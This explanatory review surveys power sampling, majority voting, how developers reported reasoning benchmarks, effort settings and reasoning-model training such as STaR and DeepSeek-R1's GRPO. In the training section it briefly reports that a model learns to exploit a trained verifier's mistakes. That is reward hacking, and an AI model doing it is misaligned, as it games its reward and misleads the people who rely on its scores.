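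Sampling from this distribution directly would require adding up p^α over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities. Their program writes up to 3,072 tokens in blocks of 192. After adding a block, it repeats these steps ten times:

1. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far.
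2. Write a new version from that position to the end of the block, at a temperature of 0.25.
3. Accept the new version or keep the old one, according to a probability that depends on both.

If x is the old version and y the new one, the probability of accepting y is

min(1, (p(y)/p(x))^α × q(x | y)/q(y | x))

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current text is x. The second ratio corrects for the fact that the program proposes some texts more often than others. If it is 1 and y is half as probable as x, the program accepts y with probability (1/2)⁴, or one time in 16. With enough proposals, the texts follow the power distribution, but nothing guarantees that ten per block are enough.

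### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their method with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning on problems from the MATH training set. All these figures are for one answer per question.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling (%) | Temperature 0.25 (%) | Power sampling (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
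| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
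| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without further training, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH-500 for the two Qwen models. Low temperature alone produced most of the improvement over ordinary sampling, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison is less informative for Phi because reinforcement learning barely improved its math scores and lowered its programming scores.

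The HumanEval results also depend heavily on the test setup. With ordinary sampling, the same Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.0% of the programming problems in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), compared with 32.9% in Karan and Du's tests. Karan and Du's sampler raised the 64.0% to 76.2%, a gain of 12 points rather than the 29 they had reported. Their trained model scored 56.1%, which is below the untrained baseline in *Power-SMC*, so the evidence for the sampler's apparent advantage over it on programming is weak.

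### Faster versions

Karan and Du calculate that all the rewriting makes their method generate 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH-500 solution. The proposals also have to run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, showed that power sampling is the same as low-temperature sampling with a correction for each token. The correction is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after that token, each raised to the chosen power. In the earlier example with squaring, the correction is 1 for A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for B. Multiplying the squared token probabilities by these corrections gives 0.16 and 0.12, the same weights as before. Their program estimates the correction by generating eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates. On MATH-500, this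 method cut the time per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

Azizi and colleagues' method generates 64 solutions in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. Every 64 tokens, if a few solutions have most of the weight, the program copies them and drops solutions with little weight. Azizi and colleagues measured accuracy and time on MATH-500, but took the time for Ji and colleagues' method from that team's own report.

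| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Time | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 1× | 49.6 | 1× |
| Karan and Du | 70.6 | 28.3× | 74.8 | 18.2× |
| Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 2.5–3.5× | 75.8 | 2.5–3.5× |
| Azizi and colleagues | 71.5 | 1.6× | 76.1 | 1.5× |

Across four models and four benchmarks, Azizi and colleagues' method took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, while the original took 10 to 43 times as long. These are waiting times. The program still has to compute 64 solutions, though a graphics processor can work on them in parallel.

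Majority voting is competitive with power sampling for a similar amount of computation. In Ji and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a vote over 16 samples scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0% and the sampler 70.8%. Power sampling can also be used for programs and other answers for which votes are hard to count. It added little to a model already trained with reinforcement learning, raising DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from 49.2% to 50.2%.

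### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these programs improve accuracy without coming close to the power distribution. When they ran Azizi and colleagues' method with 64 solutions, a handful soon had nearly all the weight, and the final 64 had only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α also had little effect on how probable the results were.

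A simpler procedure worked almost as well as Azizi and colleagues' method. It generated 16 solutions at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for their method and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching for probable solutions, and the exact distribution seems to matter less.

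Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4% on MATH-500, slightly better than with any sampler. Phi-3.5-mini did worse than with Azizi and colleagues' method, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short outputs. Raising probabilities to a high power favours short texts, the same bias that hurt self-consistency when Wang and colleagues weighted votes by raw probability. The samplers may avoid this collapse only because they don't fully reach the power distribution.

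Favouring probable solutions can also lead a vote to the wrong answer. Suppose three different correct solutions each have a probability of 0.2, one wrong solution has 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is scattered over other answers. The correct answer leads by 0.6 to 0.3. If each solution's probability is raised to the fourth power, the correct answer trails by 0.0048 to 0.0081.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this by reweighting eight ordinary samples per problem as power sampling with α = 4 would. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, on a set of olympiad-level problems, it fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single sample. They avoided the large losses by weighting solutions by rank and limiting how much the top ones could gain. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time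 Scaling* (2026) instead proposes sharpening the reasoning only mildly, combining the support for each answer across chains, and then sharpening the answers more strongly.

### A retest on harder problems

MATH-500 is fairly easy for recent models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tried Karan and Du's sampler on AIME as well. They used α = 4 and ten proposals per block, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for every method. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment tested only the sampling method. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6.

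| Benchmark | Model | Greedy (%) | Ordinary sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
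| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

AIME has only 30 problems a year across its two contests, so small differences mean little. Over the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 10.9% with power sampling, 9.9% with ordinary sampling and 11.7% with greedy decoding. Power sampling also increased the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. If the additional responses without answers had been correct as often as those with answers, accuracy would have been only about one point higher. The models trained by reinforcement learning remained well ahead. Zhang and colleagues trace most of those models' gains to a small share of tokens.

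On MATH-500, Karan and Du's results are closer to those of Zhang and colleagues when both are measured against low-temperature sampling. Karan and Du's largest gains are over sampling at full temperature, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Against low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's gains were 3.0 to 7.8 points, and those in the retest were 2.4 to 3.5. Differences between the models tested may explain some of the remaining gap. Azizi and colleagues also found a gain of only 2.6 points when they ran the original sampler on a version of Qwen3-4B with further training.

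The failure on AIME is most likely due to the difficulty of the problems, because the same base models improved on MATH-500 under the same settings. Power sampling helps when a model's more probable solutions tend to be correct. If a wrong solution is three times as probable as the right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 81 times as probable. Even on MATH-500, power sampling mainly made Qwen3-4B-Base more reliable on problems it could already solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once under power sampling, compared with 408 under ordinary sampling.

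Length could also have contributed, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Zhang and colleagues divided the 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks, or 512 tokens each if the blocks are equal, compared with 192 in the original experiments. Ten proposals then have to improve a much longer stretch of text, and Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more proposals. Long outputs also leave more room for loops, and favoring probable text may encourage them because repeated words are easy to predict. More proposals might improve the AIME results, but Talwar and colleagues' experiments suggest that getting closer to the power distribution might not be enough.

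## How did AI developers adopt these methods?

AI developers first used chains of thought and majority votes to raise the benchmark scores they reported. They then trained models to write steps without a special prompt, and later added settings that control how much a model reasons. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models.

### Benchmark scores in technical reports

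Google described PaLM in April 2022, about two months after Wei and colleagues released their paper on chain-of-thought prompting. The company reported that the largest PaLM scored 58% on GSM8K when the prompt included eight worked examples and a calculator redid the model's arithmetic.

Majority voting followed within months. Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports its scores for both a single greedy answer and a majority vote. On MATH, the set from which MATH-500 comes, the largest Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% with one answer and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 answers. A version with 62 billion parameters scored 43.4% with a majority vote, higher than the largest model's score with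 one answer.

OpenAI mixed prompting methods within one table of its 2023 GPT-4 report. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with five examples that showed the steps, and 86.4% on MMLU with five examples that showed only answers. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of GSM8K's training set.

By July 2024, developers commonly had models write out their steps when testing them on mathematics and science. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave MMLU scores with and without these steps. The largest model scored 87.3% with five examples and direct answers, and 88.6% with a chain of thought and no examples. The prompts also differed in their number of examples, so the 1.3-point gap is only a rough measure of what the steps added.

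### How Gemini Ultra reached 90% on MMLU

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU. It scored 90.04%, against an estimated 89.8% for the experts. The score came from a method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, which uses a majority vote only when the samples agree well enough:

1. Sample k chains of thought, for example 8 or 32.
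2. Find the most common final answer and its share of the votes.
3. If the share is above a threshold, return that answer.
4. Otherwise ignore the chains and return the model's greedy direct answer.

Google chose the threshold using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model writes 32 chains. If 24 of them (75%) choose B, the program returns B. If 14 choose B, 10 choose C and 8 choose D, B leads with only 44%, so the program returns the answer the model gives without reasoning, which could be C.

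Google also applied the method to GPT-4. These are the MMLU scores for both models.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Vote above the threshold, otherwise direct answer | 90.0 | 87.3 |

The routed method always returns either the vote's answer or the direct answer, so subtracting the scores shows where Gemini Ultra's improvement came from. Where the samples agreed, using the vote instead of the direct answer added 90.0 − 84.0 = 6 points to the overall score. Where they disagreed, using the direct answer instead of the vote added 90.0 − 85.0 = 5 points. Compared with always answering directly, voting on every question therefore gains six points and loses five, for the net gain of one point in the table.

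Many MMLU questions test recall, and Sprague and colleagues found that written steps add almost nothing on such questions. That may be why direct answers were a good fallback for Gemini Ultra, but it does not explain why GPT-4 gained 3.1 points from the vote and nothing more from the routing.

Which model scored higher depended on the method. GPT-4 was slightly ahead with direct answers and 2.3 points ahead with a plain vote. Gemini Ultra was ahead only with routing, by 2.7 points. In its main discussion of the result, Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 with five examples and no vote. The difference is 3.6 points, but Gemini Ultra's score relied on 32 chains per question and a tuned threshold, whereas GPT-4's came from a single answer.

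The claim about human experts also depends on the routing, since Gemini Ultra scored almost six points below them when it answered directly. The 90% score fairly measures what the model could do with that much computation, but someone who asked it a question once and got a short answer should have expected accuracy closer to 84%.

The GSM8K comparison has a similar problem. Google reported 94.4% for Gemini Ultra with self-consistency and said the previous best, 92%, used the same prompting technique. OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting but did not mention a vote over sampled answers.

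### Models that write steps unasked

Chat models began to write steps without a special prompt after developers added worked solutions to their training data. Google did this in 2022 with its Flan models, which it fine-tuned on many tasks at once. Training only on tasks with short answers made the models worse at chain-of-thought reasoning, and adding nine datasets with written steps prevented this. Later chat models usually work through a mathematics problem even when the prompt contains only the question, which is why Ariel and colleagues found so much reasoning in answers that were meant to be direct.

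In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain for signs of misbehaviour. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the model's weights and let users read its reasoning in full.

Both companies reported 2024 AIME results for a single sample and for self-consistency over 64 samples, which they called "consensus."

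| Model | One sample (%) | Consensus of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek released with R1, scored lower than o1 with one sample and higher with 64. The test has only 30 problems, so R1-Zero's lead with 64 samples amounts to one problem. R1 itself scored 79.8% with one sample. OpenAI also reported 93% for o1 when a learned scoring model chose among 1,000 samples per problem, which is best-of-n selection on a scale few users could afford.

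The way developers calculated single-sample scores had also changed. Earlier reports usually scored one greedy answer per problem. DeepSeek averaged over as many as 64 sampled answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6, because greedy decoding made long chains more likely to repeat themselves. This average estimates pass@1 and varies less by chance, which matters on a test of 30 problems.

### The dispute over Grok 3

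Consensus scores caused a public argument in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. xAI's chart of 2025 AIME results showed two Grok 3 reasoning models scoring higher than OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model at its highest effort setting. The Grok bars included a consensus of 64 samples, which brought Grok 3 to 93.3%, while the o3-mini bar showed only a single-sample score.

OpenAI employees objected that xAI's chart left out o3-mini's consensus score. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. TechCrunch reported in *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) that both Grok models scored below o3-mini when each model was given one sample per question.

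He was partly right. OpenAI's charts for o1 did put the consensus score on top of the single-sample score in the same bar. But they compared OpenAI's own models and gave both scores for each one, so readers could compare the models on the same type of score. Readers could not do this with xAI's chart for the most important comparison, between xAI's models and a competitor's.

### From token budgets to effort levels

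Because users of reasoning models pay more for longer chains, developers added ways to control the length. Some early controls set a token budget. Google's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A budget of zero turns thinking off in the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Google warns that the answer may still contain text that looks like reasoning.

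A user who sets a token budget has to guess how much reasoning a question needs. One of Google's code examples gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0. In the sample output, the model used 886 tokens of thinking, although the equation is easy to factor.

Developers have since replaced budgets with a few named levels and let the model decide how much to write within each. Google made this change with Gemini 3 in November 2025, when *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a "thinking level". Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as relative allowances that do not guarantee a specific number of tokens.

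Anthropic moved more gradually. According to AWS, which sells access to Claude models, Claude Opus 4.5 required a token budget for reasoning, Opus 4.6 accepted a budget but could also set the amount of reasoning itself, and Opus 4.7 no longer accepted one. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists better performance than with a fixed budget as an advantage of the newer method.

A user who chooses an effort level is still adding something to the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the system writes the chosen level into the text the model receives. The model has learned in training how to respond to it. The setting can also affect more than the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to its programming tool, at higher effort the model also reads more files, runs more checks and does more of a long task before returning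 to the user.

Companies charge for all of this reasoning. In one of Anthropic's examples, 312 of a reply's 348 output tokens are thinking, so the user pays for roughly nine tokens of reasoning for each token of answer. A low cap on total output can leave a user paying for reasoning and getting no answer, the same problem that lowered scores in the experiments by Nie and colleagues. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying its models.

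### Can users switch reasoning off?

OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that set reasoning effort to "none". In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that disables thinking returns an error, and so does one that sets a token budget. Users of Claude Fable 5.2 can choose among five effort levels, with "high" as the default. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google offers low, medium and high, with medium as the default and no setting for off. (Google's list dates from early November 2026, so it does not cover models released later that month.)

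OpenAI has twice changed its policy on whether users can turn reasoning off. They could not do so in its reasoning models before GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's reference for programmers. GPT-5.1 did not reason unless the user asked it to, and GPT-5.6 still accepted "none", the setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra removed that setting, but cheaper models in the same family, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, still have it. OpenAI suggests "none" for uses where speed matters most, such as voice and classification.

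These models can answer without reasoning first, but users cannot force them to. Anthropic says that Claude may skip thinking on simple requests and that no effort level guarantees it. Google gives a similar warning about Gemini.

This affects research as well as cost. Researchers cannot use Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline with Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic returns an error when a request contains the beginning of the model's reply. They can therefore measure the gain only against an answer that may already contain reasoning.

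### Several attempts at once

Developers also sell modes that do more work on each question, such as Google's Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes the mode's results to parallel reasoning, which explores several hypotheses at once. Deep Think scored 41.0% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. Google had reported 37.5% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date* describes an earlier version as running several reasoning agents and then selecting, refining or merging their best ideas.

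That last step goes beyond self-consistency, because a vote can only return an answer that one of the samples already reached. A model that reads several attempts could combine a correct first half from one with a correct second half from another. It could also reject a correct majority answer, so the benefit depends on how well the model judges the attempts.

OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. The mode is separate from the effort setting, so a user can combine pro mode with medium effort. OpenAI says that pro mode performs more model work and that it charges for all the tokens used at the model's standard rate. It does not say whether the extra work consists of parallel samples, a longer chain of thought, a verifier or some mixture.

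When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model scored 78.2% on GPQA Diamond with extended thinking, and 84.8% with parallel sampling that used computation equal to 256 samples and a learned model to choose among them. Claude Fable 5.2 does some of the extra work without a separate mode. Anthropic observed that at high effort settings in a programming product, the model started subagents (other copies of a model) to review its work.

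These descriptions omit details that readers need to compare the modes with the methods researchers have tested, especially the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. Comparing one company's parallel mode with another's standard mode can therefore mislead readers as the Grok 3 chart did, but without the labels that let OpenAI's employees spot the problem.

### What happened to "think step by step"?

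The three companies now give different advice. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests prompts about initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, and none includes an instruction to think step by step. Users who want more reasoning raise the effort level.

Anthropic also recommends changing the effort level first, but suggests wording for finer control. Adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages Claude to think, and "Answer directly without deliberating." discourages it. These phrases affect whether the model reasons at all, whereas Kojima and colleagues used their sentence to start reasoning in a model that would otherwise have answered at once.

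The discouraging phrase no longer works reliably on every model. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, although it usually worked on the previous version. Anthropic advises developers to compare accuracy, speed and token use with and without such phrases on a sample of their own requests. This is sensible because the effect of a phrase has varied so much between models.

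Google's advice is closest to the older practice. Its *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a general description of the desired result and adding step-by-step instructions only if the first attempt fails. These instructions spell out the steps for the model to follow, so they are closer to least-to-most prompting than to a single encouraging sentence. Google also recommends including several example questions with answers, while DeepSeek found that examples made R1 worse. Google's examples may do less harm than worked solutions in an unfamiliar style because they show only the desired answers, with no reasoning for the model to copy.

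### What outsiders can no longer see or change

Developers of commercial models now normally hide the chain of thought. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but does not return their text. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, and charges for the full chain either way. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning, with a summary if the user asks for one. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions to check whether the steps were sound. Users of these commercial models cannot do the same, although they can count the tokens they paid for.

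Developers have also restricted the decoding settings that much of the earlier research relied on. OpenAI says that when reasoning is on, users of GPT-6 models must omit the temperature setting and cannot request token probabilities. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the temperature. Google still accepts a temperature for Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises keeping it at 1.0 because lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. Outside researchers therefore cannot run greedy decoding on some flagship models, and without token probabilities they cannot weight votes by confidence or try power sampling.

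Self-consistency requires none of this access as long as the answers vary between requests, but the obstacle is the price. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a 5,000-token reply costs $0.20, and a vote over 32 such replies costs $6.40 per question.

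## How did these methods shape the training of reasoning models?

Prompting and voting leave a model's weights unchanged, so every new question requires the worked examples or extra samples again. In 2022 researchers began training models on their own chains of thought, keeping only those that reached the correct answer or the most common answer among the samples. DeepSeek-R1 and similar reasoning models are trained with a related procedure that rewards correct final answers and places few limits on the steps before them.

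### Training on chains that reach the right answer

Many datasets pair questions with answers, but few include written solutions. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model supply the missing steps. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a loop:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples, and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the chains that end in the correct answer and discard the rest.
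3. Fine-tune the original model on the chains that remain.
4. Return to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. For the questions it got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a chain of reasoning that leads to it. They then removed the hint from the training data, as if the model had found the chain unaided.

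The STaR paper tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. The loop raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints added 0.6 points of that gain.

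The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so about one guess in five passes whatever the reasoning. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers, but more of them came with bad reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse. The loop also works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. It could not get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

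### Training on the majority's chains

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, removed the need for an answer key. The largest PaLM model wrote 32 reasoning chains for each training question, and a program kept the ones that reached the most common answer. In one problem, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, then tips 20% of the total. Two chains add an $18 tip to $90 and answer $108. A third calculates the tip on the main courses alone and answers $96, so the program discards it.

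The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM on the remaining chains. To keep the model from depending on one kind of prompt, they presented each chain with and without worked examples, and included versions with only the final answer. These are the results on GSM8K.

| Method of answering | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.9 | 32.2 |
| One chain of thought | 56.5 | 73.5 |
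| Majority vote | 74.4 | 82.1 |

After training, a single chain of thought was almost as accurate as a majority vote had been before, so most of the benefit of voting now required sampling many chains only once, during training. The improvement depended partly on training on the chains themselves. When Huang and colleagues trained on the voted answers alone, accuracy with one chain rose only to 61.6%.

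The program could not detect when the majority answer was wrong. On GSM8K, however, majorities for wrong answers tended to be small, so they contributed fewer chains to the training data. The trained model also improved on some tasks outside its training set, including AQuA (from 35.8% to 39.0%) and StrategyQA (from 75.3% to 77.8%).

The 2022 Flan models learned from reasoning chains that people had written, whereas the two self-training methods selected from a model's own solutions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes training the first Flan model, which had 137 billion parameters, on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions so that it could do new tasks without examples. The 2022 versions added the nine datasets with written steps, which kept this kind of training from weakening chain-of-thought reasoning.

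### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to increase the average reward its outputs receive. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their loop approximates this, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A chain with a reward of 0 doesn't affect the update, so giving it that reward is equivalent to discarding it.

The method behind DeepSeek-R1 also learns from the wrong solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model samples a group of solutions to one question, a program rewards each solution, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the solution's advantage:

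Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for solution i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model tries the cafeteria problem four times and answers 9, 27, 3 and 29. Only 9 is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the first solution more probable and the other three less probable.

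If three of the four were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have −1.73. The rarer result in a group therefore has the stronger effect. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the group would provide no information about which solutions to prefer.

Every part of a solution gets the same advantage, so a correct solution that includes a pointless detour makes the detour more likely too. To keep the model from changing too fast, the algorithm limits how much any solution can gain from a single update and penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

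The older standard algorithm, PPO, uses a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished solution. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long chains, where the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier. Averaging the rewards of a group of solutions avoids this prediction.

Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for math answers that matched a reference answer and for code that passed tests. They also rewarded it for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate tagged sections. They did not use a trained verifier to reward reasoning tasks, because they had found that the model learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes during large-scale training. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of this problem on GSM8K.

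DeepSeek also tried two other ideas from earlier work, verifiers that score individual steps and tree search, but gave up on using them for training. Step-level verifiers, like the one Lightman and colleagues built, require a clear definition of a step and a reliable way to judge it. Tree search was difficult because there are an enormous number of ways to continue a text, and because it depended on a model that could judge partial solutions accurately.

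### Higher scores and longer chains

DeepSeek first applied this training directly to a base model, without worked solutions, to produce R1-Zero. Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME with one sample rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had originally reported a final accuracy of 71.0%. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

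The reasoning chains grew throughout training, some to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Words that suggest checking or doubt, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about step 8,000.

The growth in chain length came partly from the training settings, though Guo and colleagues attribute it solely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and chain length jumped. The training rewarded whatever led to correct answers, and longer chains could lead to them only if they fit within the limit.

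A comparison with GPT-4o suggests why voting is a poor substitute for this training. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and voting over 16 of its samples barely helped, even though the samples used about 11,400 tokens in total. Guo and colleagues explain that separate samples cannot build on each other, whereas a model can return to a mistake and correct it within a long chain. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer chains.

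R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages, with these results on the 2024 AIME:

| Stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 varied examples | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 |

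R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on this test, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The extra training stages mainly improved readability, writing and the ability to follow instructions.

About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning solutions. To collect them, DeepSeek sampled several solutions per question from the partly trained model and kept only the correct ones, much as STaR does. It also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after this fine-tuning, but only 47.0% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Imitating a stronger model's successful chains worked better and took less compute. Huang and colleagues had reported a similar benefit from imitation in 2022, when an 8-billion-parameter PaLM went from 5.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K after training on the largest PaLM's chains.

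### Which links are documented?

The self-training methods grew out of prompting. For CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues started with the ten questions from Wei and colleagues' prompt and slightly edited the written steps. They also suggested using a majority vote where no answer key exists, citing the original self-consistency paper. Huang and colleagues implemented a version of this idea. They used worked examples from Wei and colleagues, and one of their training formats included the sentence "Let's think step by step". Their co-authors included Xuezhi Wang, the lead author of the self-consistency paper.

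R1-Zero is less closely connected to these methods. Guo and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and STaR as earlier work, but stress that R1-Zero had no initial training on written solutions. Its training prompt instructed it to reason before answering, so it still relied on a form of zero-shot prompting. Like self-consistency, GRPO samples several solutions to one question, but it compares their rewards instead of taking a vote on their answers. Its developers designed it as a simpler version of PPO.

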